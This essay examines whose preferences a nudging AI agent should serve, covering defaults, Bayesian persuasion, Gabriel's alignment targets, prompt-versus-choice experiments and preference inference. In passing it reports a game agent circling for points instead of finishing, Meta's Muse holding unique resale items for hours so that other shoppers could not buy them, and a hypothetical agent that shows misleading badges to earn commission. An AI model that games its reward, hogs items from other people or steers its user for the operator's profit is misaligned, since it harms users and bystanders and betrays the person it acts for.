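# Whose preferences an AI agent should optimise when it nudges the user it acts for

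## What a nudging agent does and who has a stake in its goal

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on someone's behalf. It may sort what that person sees, give advice, or buy and book things. These actions also influence what the person chooses. If a shopping agent lists one kettle first, more people will buy it, whether or not anybody planned that. Developers therefore have to choose a goal for this influence. The usual first answer is "Do what the user wants", but that can mean several different goals.

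Suppose a personal agent orders a user's dinner. In January she told it that she wants to eat better. Most nights since then, when it has shown her the options, she has picked a burger from the same fast-food chain. A noodle bar pays the operator (the company that runs the agent and sets its goal) a commission on each order the agent sends. One evening she types "get me some dinner" and puts the phone down.

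Her remark in January is a stated preference, something a person says they want, and it points to the grain bowl from the café. Her order history suggests a revealed preference, one inferred from a person's choices, and it points to the burger. Neither is enough to determine her reflective preference, which is what she would endorse with the relevant information and time to think. That might be a burger on Fridays and grain bowls on other weekdays, or she might decide that eating better was a New Year's whim. What is best for her welfare, or how well her life goes for her, could differ from all of these preferences. The operator earns most if she orders noodles.

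### Nudges and defaults

A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or changing its cost much. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives a standard example, in which putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge but banning or taxing unhealthy food is not. By the same test, an agent is nudging when it lists the grain bowl first, but not when it adds two dollars to the price of the burger or refuses to order burgers.

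The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term choice architecture in 2008. It refers to how options are presented to a person, including their order, their wording, the length of the shortlist, and how many taps it takes to choose each one. It also includes the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing.

Defaults can have a very strong effect on what people do. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea in which automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%, although workers could opt out. Other nudges have much smaller effects. Letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' cut consumption by about 2% on average. The dinner agent's nudges are mostly strong ones, because whatever it puts in the basket is the default, and people hand over a chore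 like this so that they don't have to think about it.

It is hard to see how the agent could stay neutral, because any list puts some restaurant first. Sorting by price favours the cheap places, and sorting by distance favours the near ones. A random shuffle favours no restaurant over many evenings, but each evening something still comes first. Showing all two hundred restaurants in town doesn't help much either, since a tired person will probably go to the one she knows. If the agent never mentions the January resolution, the burger chain benefits because the user falls back on habit, and if it does mention it, the café benefits. The agent will therefore influence the choice in some direction, by design or by accident, though it can push gently or hard and make refusal easy or tedious.

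Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion is a formal economic model of steering by information. In Frey and Ethayarajh's summary, a sender (here the agent) and a receiver (the user) start with the same beliefs about some uncertain fact. Before learning the fact, the sender commits to a rule for which signal to show in each case. The receiver, who knows the rule, sees the signal, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action she judges best. The sender chooses the rule that maximises the expected value of its own utility function, *v*.

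An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *v*. Suppose the noodle bar suits the user on 30% of evenings, and she orders from it whenever she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her that evening. The agent can put a "good for tonight" badge on the noodle bar.

- If *v* is her satisfaction, the badge appears on exactly the right 30% of evenings, and those are the evenings on which she orders noodles.
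- If *v* is the commission, the agent also shows the badge on three sevenths of the wrong evenings, which adds another 30% of all evenings. A badge now means a chance of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. That is just enough, so she orders noodles 60% of the time.

In the second case, half of her noodle dinners are mistakes, and on average she gains nothing by following the badge. The menu and prices are the same in both cases. The model assumes she knows the rule and reasons perfectly about it, and it leaves out inertia, which is a good part of why defaults work.

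### Ranking, advising and acting

How much an agent can steer a user depends on what it does for her. An agent that ranks a feed of restaurants controls little more than their position, and the user still scans the list and taps. In a conversation, the agent chooses which facts to mention and how to present them ("the burger place is quick tonight"), though the user can ask questions and argue. An agent with delegated authority places the order itself, and the user may never learn what the alternatives were.

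In *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from August 2026, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) distinguishes chatbots from agents. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. Once the user has set a goal, an agent running on the same language model chooses its own actions and carries out the task in many steps, using outside tools and remembering earlier sessions. Some agents pause for approval before each action, while others run a whole workflow unsupervised. Stanford HAI treats how much an agent does without supervision as a design choice, and stresses that it matters who makes that choice.

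By late 2026, agents that act for users were ordinary consumer products. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States on 8 September. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to a company post quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It can also order groceries, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), a task close to the dinner example. By 9 November it had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026). Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, it can use the payment method the user has saved in the wallet. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved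 purchase.

OpenAI's equivalent is Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Dots launched on 29 September, at first for subscribers on its more expensive plans; the user connects apps and defines what the agent may do on its own. On 2 December the company extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026) reported that day in *Dots opens up* that a dot can now sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager, and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect its work. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such an agent decides which choices to raise,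 when to raise them, and how to present them. A dinner agent that worked this way could suggest the grain bowl at five o'clock, before she is hungry.

OpenAI and Meta both have the user approve purchases. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Plus and Pro subscribers in the US approve a dot's purchases through a feature called Wallet. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires a separate approval for each Muse purchase, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a card. Approval limits what an agent can spend, but it does less to limit steering, because an agent that presents one dinner for approval has already discarded every other restaurant.

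People may not look closely at the button either. The consumer technology site Techlicious cites the AI company Anthropic as saying that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic links this rate to "approval fatigue". Users would also approve most prompts from a good agent, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether they were inattentive or were right to trust it.

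### Six candidate goals

The best-known list of things an agent could aim at comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel separates six targets, thinking mainly of one person with one agent. An agent told "get me some dinner" would order different food depending on which target it aimed at.

| Target | The agent does... | Tonight's dinner |
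|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | Any dinner at all, since the message contains nothing about health or price |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by it | A meal she will actually eat, at her address and her usual price, perhaps with January in mind |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | The burger |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | Whatever she would pick knowing the salt, the cost and how she will feel tomorrow; possibly still the burger |
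| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | Probably the grain bowl, with some weight for pleasure and for her having a say |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Depends on the standards; they might rule out meat, or a restaurant that cheats its staff |

The first two rows draw on stated preferences, and reflective preference is closest to the fourth. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase that could fit several rows.

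Gabriel finds problems with using any of these targets alone. An agent that follows instructions literally may give the user what she asked for but not what she wanted, as happened to King Midas. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Understanding what the user means fixes this failure, but she may mean something foolish or harmful. Her behaviour can be observed, but people choose things that hurt them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they care too little about the future. They also adapt to what they have, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little, and an agent that serves those wants will keep things as they are.

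Moving to informed preferences removes the errors that come from ignorance. But the agent can then no longer rely on observation alone, because it must correct what it observes, and somebody has to choose the correction. Informed preferences can also still be harmful. Gabriel points to Hume's view that full knowledge and sound reasoning are compatible with any end, including self-destruction.

Well-being does better on this point. Gabriel thinks people disagree only fairly narrowly about its nature, and that most would accept goods such as health, security, relationships and autonomy. Since autonomy is one of these goods, even an agent devoted to the user's welfare would have some reason to let her have the burger. But well-being can't settle what she is entitled to, since stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel ultimately prefers the sixth target, in the form of principles that leave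 room for the user's own direction within limits set by harm and by other people's claims. The rest of the paper is about whose principles these should be.

The six do not include the operator's revenue, which few people would defend as the goal an agent ought to pursue. A company can still train an agent towards it, or towards something that tracks it, so an agent might have that goal in practice.

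### Who has a stake

The user's money, health and accounts are at stake. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported in the week of Muse's launch that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. An agent also needs to know a lot about the user to order well. Stanford HAI warns that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life can infer illness or financial distress from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

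The operator wants her to keep using the service, and may also want her to choose particular things. The commission in the dinner example makes this clear, but an operator's interests are harder to identify in real products. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Muse is free for most users, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, and that Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, reported that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. That promise concerns advertising income, and an operator can have other sources of income.

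Sellers want the agent to pick them, and they can try to influence it without paying its operator. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs of this in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had an OpenAI model, standing in for ChatGPT, make a selection decision about each listing. They then trained a second model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. How much the text improves the predictions, in bits, measures how much usable information the listing contains about the agent's decision. After ChatGPT's release, this rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest increase possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people.

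Frey and Ethayarajh call such changes mecha-nudges, meaning shifts in presentation that steer machines but leave the choice much the same for humans. Their data are observational, so sellers may have been targeting AI agents deliberately or only copying listings that sold well. More information in a listing also makes the agent's decision easier to predict from the text, but not necessarily more favourable to the seller. Still, listings with more information did better commercially after ChatGPT's release and not before. The noodle bar in the example could therefore rewrite its menu for the agent instead of paying the commission, so an agent that nudges its user may itself have been nudged by a seller.

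People outside the transaction also have a stake in the agent's goal. For a dinner order, they include the courier, the kitchen staff and whoever shares the user's table. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a clearer example, from a test by the technology site The Verge. The luxury resale site The RealReal lets a shopper reserve an item for 20 minutes. Meta's agent, Muse, kept renewing its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind products for hours without buying any of them, and no other shopper could buy them during that time.

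## Learning what a user wants from words and from choices

The dinner agent has two kinds of evidence about its user: what she told it in January and what she has ordered since. Most agents have both kinds, and each goes through several steps before it affects what the agent does.

An instruction is the simpler case. The user types "I want to eat better", the software includes that sentence in the language model's prompt whenever the agent orders food, and the model works out what it means for tonight's dinner. Ratings take longer to have an effect. The user says which of two dinners she liked more, and after enough comparisons a training algorithm fits a reward function, a formula that scores each option, so that the dinners she preferred score higher. The agent then looks for new dinners with high scores. According to Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic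 AI Systems*, learning from ratings suits tastes that people can recognise but can't describe, such as taste in music.

An operator can learn from a user's choices without asking her anything. It logs what she clicked, bought or skipped, and fits a model that predicts what she will pick next. Recommender systems usually fill the gaps in one person's log with data from other people's, on the assumption that users who have behaved alike want similar things. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that many platforms have dropped ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict clicks, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out what people want, because what people click on social media can differ from what they want.

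Users leave things out when they say what they want. In an example from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. People also adjust their answers to look good, and the phrasing of a question can change what they say.

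A record of a user's choices doesn't show the reasons for them. Forty burger orders in a log reflect habit, tiredness, mistakes and what was available, as well as what the user likes. The log may not record whether a café she didn't order from was open, or whether she scrolled down far enough to see it. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an agent watching someone's trades may conclude that she turned down shares she never looked at.

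### A test of prompts against choices

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, compared learning from people's words with learning from their choices. They recruited US adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with similar average payoffs or no obvious shortcut for choosing between them.

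The other six tested for inconsistencies of a kind the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. When people can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, many take the $30 (the probabilities are from the experiment, the prizes invented). When the options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, many of the same people choose the chance of $40, although the only change is that both chances have been divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch.

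Next, participants wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their 13 choices. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write a good prompt. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs much like the first set, without knowing that these choices would serve as the benchmark.

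For each participant, Ellis and Huang then set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the first 13 choices and the other received the prompt. They also tried several variations.

| Information about the participant | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
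| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with a standard economic model instead of an AI agent | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically solid, but it is small compared with the 65% that an agent got right knowing nothing about the participant (first row). The agent could do this because people choose alike on many of these lotteries. A prompt added six points to that baseline, and the choices added nine. Two choices matched the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the Allais-type pairs. Easy pairs reveal little about a person because almost everyone answers them the same way.

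The participants' prompts seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a prompt from the same 13 choices, the prompt did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters against the participants' 239, and used words like "expected" and "value" far more often, where people wrote "highest" and "chance". A written description can therefore convey much the same information as the choices, but Claude had to see the choices first, so the agent would still need to watch the user. A description might let the agent show her what it has concluded so that she can correct it. The quality of the writing also mattered, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 71% with its own prompts and 74% with Claude's.

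Results varied widely between participants. The choice-based agent did better for 46% of them and the prompt-based agent for 28%, while the two tied for the remaining 27% (figures are rounded). The agents did not differ significantly for participants who showed none of the Allais-type inconsistencies. Each inconsistency was associated with a 4.1-point drop in the prompt-based agent's accuracy, but only a 2.6-point drop in the choice-based agent's. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with these inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but can't spell out.

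Participants could not tell which channel worked better for them. Ellis and Huang asked each participant to choose one of the two agents to make decisions for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the errors came from their expectations. This is a problem for any product that lets users decide whether their agent should learn from their instructions or their history.

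The benchmark was always what the same person chose later in the session, so it measures prediction, not welfare. If a participant misread a lottery and took the worse one, an agent had to make the same mistake to be scored correct. An agent given the prompt "I gamble too much, so be more careful than I am" would have lost points each time it declined a gamble the participant took. This may not matter much with lotteries, as few people make resolutions about them. But Ellis and Huang note that present bias (giving too much weight to the immediate) and the wish to look good would make words and choices diverge, and that it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers. The burger and the January remark are an example of this.

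### When people differ in how well they instruct

If people's prompts vary, their agents' results should vary too. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested this with negotiations over an imaginary used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would haggle with other participants' agents, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so they had $4,000 to divide, and each side got nothing if the talks failed. Participants earned a larger bonus the more their agent won.

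The setup gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Outcomes still varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. The content of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. A better model made little difference.

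Imas and colleagues call the skill involved "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Here a weak prompt cost its author money, whereas in Ellis and Huang's experiment a vague one led to a few more wrong predictions. An agent that learned from choices would depend less on how well its user writes, but it would also copy her habits. If she haggles badly, her past choices would do little to help it get a good price.

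### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Suppose an agent had watched its user for so long that it could predict every order she would ever place. It still could not work out from her orders alone what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with a simple model of a person. It has three parts:

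- a policy, *π*, which is what she does in each situation;
- a reward function, *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it;
- a planner, *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. All of her reasoning is in the planner, including her biases and errors.

The agent sees the user's policy *π* and has to find the planner *p* and reward function *R* that produced it. By the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. Everything the user does is therefore compatible with every possible set of wants.

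A small example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the user orders a burger when she eats alone and a grain bowl when a friend is over. Here are two opposite reward functions, *R* and −*R*:

| Evening | Her order | Scores under *R* | Scores under −*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Burger | Burger 1, bowl 0 | Burger −1, bowl 0 |
| With a friend | Grain bowl | Burger 0, bowl 1 | Burger 0, bowl −1 |

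If she scores dinners by *R* and follows the rule "take the option with the highest score", she orders the burger when she is alone and the bowl when she is in company. She orders the same things if she scores dinners by −*R* and follows the rule "take the option with the lowest score". She gets what she wants every night on the first account and never on the second. When she is alone at home, an agent that tried to satisfy her wants would therefore send her a burger on the first account and a grain bowl on the second. On a third account, every dinner scores zero and she orders purely from habit. All three accounts would get the same mark in an experiment like Ellis and Huang's.

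A user's orders can't rule out that she always picks what she likes least. We reject that account because of what we already believe about people. Her orders also can't settle which of two more plausible accounts is right. Perhaps she loves burgers and chooses well, or perhaps she would rather have the grain bowl but takes whatever is quick and familiar when she is tired. If the café became just as quick and she switched, the second account would look better, but only if we assume that she chooses well once speed is equal, which is again an assumption about her planner.

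Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. The absurd pairs are very short, because a program can build each of them from the policy in a step or two. Reversing both signs, as in the table, adds almost nothing to the length of any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would find sensible is longer than the absurd ones, since it has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include that difference.

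The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If brains do work by combining wants with flawed reasoning, a sensible account of the two could be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. Physicists face a similar problem, since a "law" that merely listed every event would fit all the data, and they still rely on simplicity. But even if the sensible account is the shortest, its mirror image, with the wants and the reasoning both reversed, is only slightly longer, so a small difference in length would decide whether someone is judged to like her dinner or hate it. A brain may also have no separate part that holds its wants, and then the shortest description of her behaviour might not include wants at all.

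### What inference methods assume

Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer preferences from behaviour, get round the theorem by assuming a planner in advance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common assumptions. The first is that the person always chooses optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that she chooses better options more often but makes random mistakes. The third, maximal causal entropy, is also that she is nearly optimal, with some randomness.

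Boltzmann rationality assumes that the user chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to *e*^(*βQ*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's long-run value to her and *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. If she orders the burger on 80% of evenings and the grain bowl on 20%, the ratio is 4, so with *β* set to 1 the method infers that the burger is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than the bowl. It always infers that she values most whatever she chooses most often. It can therefore allow for an occasional mistake, but it will treat a mistake she makes most nights as a preference.

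Skalse and Abate analysed mathematically how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward function becomes wrong, and concluded that very mild departures can produce very large errors. They also cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, in which wrong assumptions about the options a person had were catastrophic in some cases. If the café stops delivering at eight and the user orders at nine every night, a method that treats the café as available will count each order as a rejection of it.

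More realistic assumptions about how people behave help. For example, a method can account for people's tendency to discount the future hyperbolically, giving outsize weight to what they can have right now. It may then recognise the burger as a lapse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that errors in the inferred reward shrink as the assumed behaviour gets closer to real behaviour. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data before learning the reward function, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

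Each of these methods relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the user's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they settle what counts as a reasonable want or choice. People make them about each other all the time and often agree, so they must share some. An agent needs them even to use the January remark. Typing "I want to eat better" is also behaviour, and it is evidence of what the user wants only if the agent assumes that people mostly mean such things. To decide which of her choices to treat as mistakes, the agent needs a view about what is good for her as well as statistics.

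### "Do as I say, not as I do"

Sometimes a user knows that she chooses badly and wants her agent to do better. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this in relation to attitudes to risk. In one of their examples, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate tries the fashionable one and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree about the restaurants and the odds, so an agent would need more information than that to choose for either of them.

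Clatterbuck and colleagues think that whether Kate's agent should be as cautious as she is depends on why she is cautious. If her caution is just a strategy for getting good dinners, an agent with a better strategy serves her well. But if she dislikes the gamble itself, an agent that gambles for her does something she minds, even if she gets the table.

The question is more serious for retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for model portfolios between 1970 and 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. A user who sells her shares whenever the market falls, and regrets it every time, could sensibly tell an agent to hold them through the next crash, but an agent trained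 on her trading history would sell.

People's answers about imaginary gambles can be a poor guide to the risks they will take. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, participants were more cautious when they played for real money than when they only imagined it. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the money was real. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not use imaginary gambles to calibrate agents. They suggest starting with a broad question, such as asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and then adjusting the answer separately for areas such as travel and money. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk.

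Holt and Laury's result shows that people are bad at forecasting their own caution. But the user who says "hold on through the crash" is giving an instruction because she expects that she would otherwise sell. Evidence that her words fail to predict her behaviour is therefore no reason to ignore them. A better reason for doubt is that she may never have seen her savings fall by 44%, and might withdraw the instruction if she did.

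Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether an agent should do what the user would do or what she thinks it should do, but they suggest that the answer may depend on the agent's role. An agent that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name represents her, so it should take roughly the risks she would take. An agent that manages her pension is closer to a tool, and the case for letting it depart from her habits is stronger.

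Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the prompt and the past choices, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference fits with how the two companies train their models. If the same held for savings, whether the agent sold in a crash could depend on which company's model it ran on.

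## Deciding which choices show what is good for the user

Suppose the dinner agent puts a grain bowl in the basket on Monday and a burger on Tuesday, and the user approves both. Her order history contains one of each only because the agent offered one of each. If the agent took Monday's order as a sign that she likes grain bowls and made them the default, it would be using its own suggestion as evidence of her wishes. When a user's choice changes with the default, the agent can't use that choice alone to decide which default to set.

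In *Which Way To Nudge?*, the legal scholar Goldin (2015) calls a feature of a decision a frame if it changes what some people choose but has no bearing on which option they prefer. Suppose the default dinner is different on two nights, and a user takes the default both times. If the default is a frame, she must get the wrong dinner on one of those nights, but her orders don't show which. They also don't show that the default is only a frame, so that is another assumption that needs support from something other than her behaviour.

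### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But the same person may judge a nudge differently at different times. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) deals with this by sorting cases into three groups.

In the first, people already know what they want. Edna, a professor, means to join her university's pension plan but hasn't got round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In the second, people struggle with self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him. Edna and Ted would approve of these nudges both beforehand and afterwards, so the standard is easy to apply. Sunstein thinks such cases are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small,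 70% said they did. It is easy to say yes to such a broad question, and doing so doesn't show that someone would welcome any particular nudge.

The third group is harder because people have no preference beforehand and would approve of either option afterwards. If Mary's government or employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she prefers it to the alternatives. If she starts in an expensive plan with fuller cover instead, she prefers that one. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't choose between the two plans. It still excludes any plan she would dislike, but going further requires asking directly about her welfare or looking at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

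The dinner user could belong to any of these groups. If she meant what she said in January and the burgers are lapses, she is like Ted. If she is content with whatever arrives, she is like Mary, and the agent could make either dinner the default with her approval. It could also order the noodles, which pay the operator a commission, and as long as she enjoyed them, that choice would pass a test based only on her opinion after the meal.

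Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, also think approval after the fact is too weak a test. They discuss a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias, on the grounds that large plates create an optical illusion that leads people to take too much. Its proponents noted that customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But diners may also judge from the size of a plate how much it is proper to take, so a smaller plate could introduce a bias instead of removing one. Nobody had established how much the diners wanted to eat, or that they had been making a mistake. Fabian and Dold would have nudges serve preferences that a person has formed by trying things and noticing, over time, how they suit her, and a five-star rating for one meal would be poor evidence of such a preference.

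### The users who follow the default

Goldin's method starts from the fact that a default changes only some people's choices. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an operator tries two defaults on dinner users picked at random. When the grain bowl is in the basket, 80% of users order it. When the burger is in the basket, 50% still swap it for the grain bowl. If nobody moves against the default, by ordering a burger only because the agent suggested a bowl, there must be three groups:

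| Users | Share | Bowl is the default | Burger is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the bowl | 50% | Bowl | Bowl |
| Always choose the burger | 20% | Burger | Burger |
| Follow the default | 30% | Bowl | Burger |

Of the 70% of users who choose consistently, 71% prefer the bowl (50 out of 70). As long as swapping is easy, these users get the dinner they choose whatever the default is, so their preference isn't a good reason to make the bowl the default. The default only matters for the other 30%, and the table doesn't show what they prefer.

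Thaler and Sunstein suggested two rules of thumb. One is to set the default that the fewest people reject. Here 20% reject the bowl and 50% reject the burger, so the default would be the bowl. The other is to set the default to the option that most people choose under both defaults, if there is one. Goldin shows that both rules reflect only the preferences of the consistent choosers, because people who follow the default never reject it. The first rule would favour the bowl even if all of the 30% who follow the default would rather have a burger.

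The followers may want different things from everyone else. Goldin suggests that experience, education and income affect how readily people follow a default, and all three also affect what people want. In the dinner example, the followers may be the most tired users, who may like burgers more than most people do.

To find out, the operator could ask a random sample of users to choose with nothing in the basket. Goldin calls such a situation a revelatory frame if the choices people make in it reflect their true preferences. Suppose 56% of the sample pick the bowl. The users who always choose it account for 50 points of that, which leaves 6 points for followers who prefer it. As a share of all followers, that is

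(0.56 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20.

The burger is the better default because only 20% of the followers prefer the bowl. Defaulting to the burger gives 94% of users the dinner they prefer, compared with 76% for the bowl, even though most users prefer the bowl.

This result depends heavily on the sample's answers. If 65% chose the bowl, the two defaults would tie, and above that the bowl would be the better default. If people give the respectable answer when asked directly, the sample could overstate the demand for grain bowls by ten points, and the operator would set the wrong default. An empty basket may not remove the pull of habit either, since last night's burger still looks like the usual order. The method also treats consistent choices as preferences, so a user who swaps every bowl for a burger and regrets it every morning counts as preferring burgers. Finally, it measures how many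 users get what they prefer, but not how much each of them cares.

When no revelatory frame is available, Goldin proposes comparing followers with consistent choosers who are alike in other respects. In his invented example, 40% of a firm's employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 70% stay in it when they have to opt out. Most of the consistent choosers want to join. But 80% of the followers have no degree, and among consistent choosers without a degree only 40% want to join. If followers want the same things as consistent choosers with the same education, about 44% of them want to join, and automatic enrolment is the wrong default. That is a strong assumption, though it becomes more plausible as the comparison accounts for more facts about each person. Goldin mentions past choices as one such fact, and an operator would have plenty of data on those.

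Liscow and Markovits, of Yale Law School, propose telling representative samples of ordinary people about the evidence, including evidence of their own biases, and letting them decide what the policy should be. An operator could do the same with a sample of its users, and the result would at least not rest on the operator's own view of what is good for them.

A personal agent has another option, because it can see the same user choose when the options are presented in different ways. If she takes whichever of the bowl and the burger is the default, but picks the burger when the agent asks an open question, then she follows defaults and probably prefers burgers. Goldin agrees that such data would settle the question, but warns that making a choice once can change how someone responds the next time. Her appetite also varies, so the agent would have to vary the default at random over many evenings,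 and she would sometimes end up with the meal she likes less.

### Looking for an error-free self

Many economists have tried to work out from a person's flawed choices what she would choose if she made no errors. They call this preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, the dinner agent should order whatever the user would pick under those conditions. Such preferences are close to the informed preferences in Gabriel's list.

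Working out what is good for someone from his choices can be quite mechanical. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about medical gambles. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 to fit his answers with a model of choice that includes common biases, such as giving losses extra weight. The doctor then sets the biases to zero and uses the rest of the model to choose for him.

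The economists Bernheim and Rangel assume less. They separate the menu, *A*, from the conditions in which someone chooses from it, *d*, such as the default or the order of the list. Under their criterion, as Ferreira (2022) states it in *Which choices merit deference?*, *x* is better than *y* for a person if and only if she never chooses *y* from any menu that also contains *x*, whatever the conditions *d*. They don't try to say what she would choose if she were perfect. They count her choices because they are hers, but only where those choices are consistent with each other.

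The dinner user has sometimes chosen the bowl over the burger and sometimes the reverse, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It may still be useful for other choices. If she has never ordered noodles when a burger was available, under any default, the criterion ranks the burger as better for her than the noodles, and the agent has a reason not to order noodles for the sake of the commission. But if she ordered noodles even once when a burger was available, that ranking would disappear. As Ferreira notes, the criterion ranks fewer things as observations accumulate, which is awkward for an agent that keeps years of records.

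Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding suspect choices, such as those people make when they can't attend to or process the information. The agent could ignore orders the user placed on nights when she was exhausted. Its estimate of her preferences would then better reflect what she wants when she is rested, although she mostly uses the agent when she is tired.

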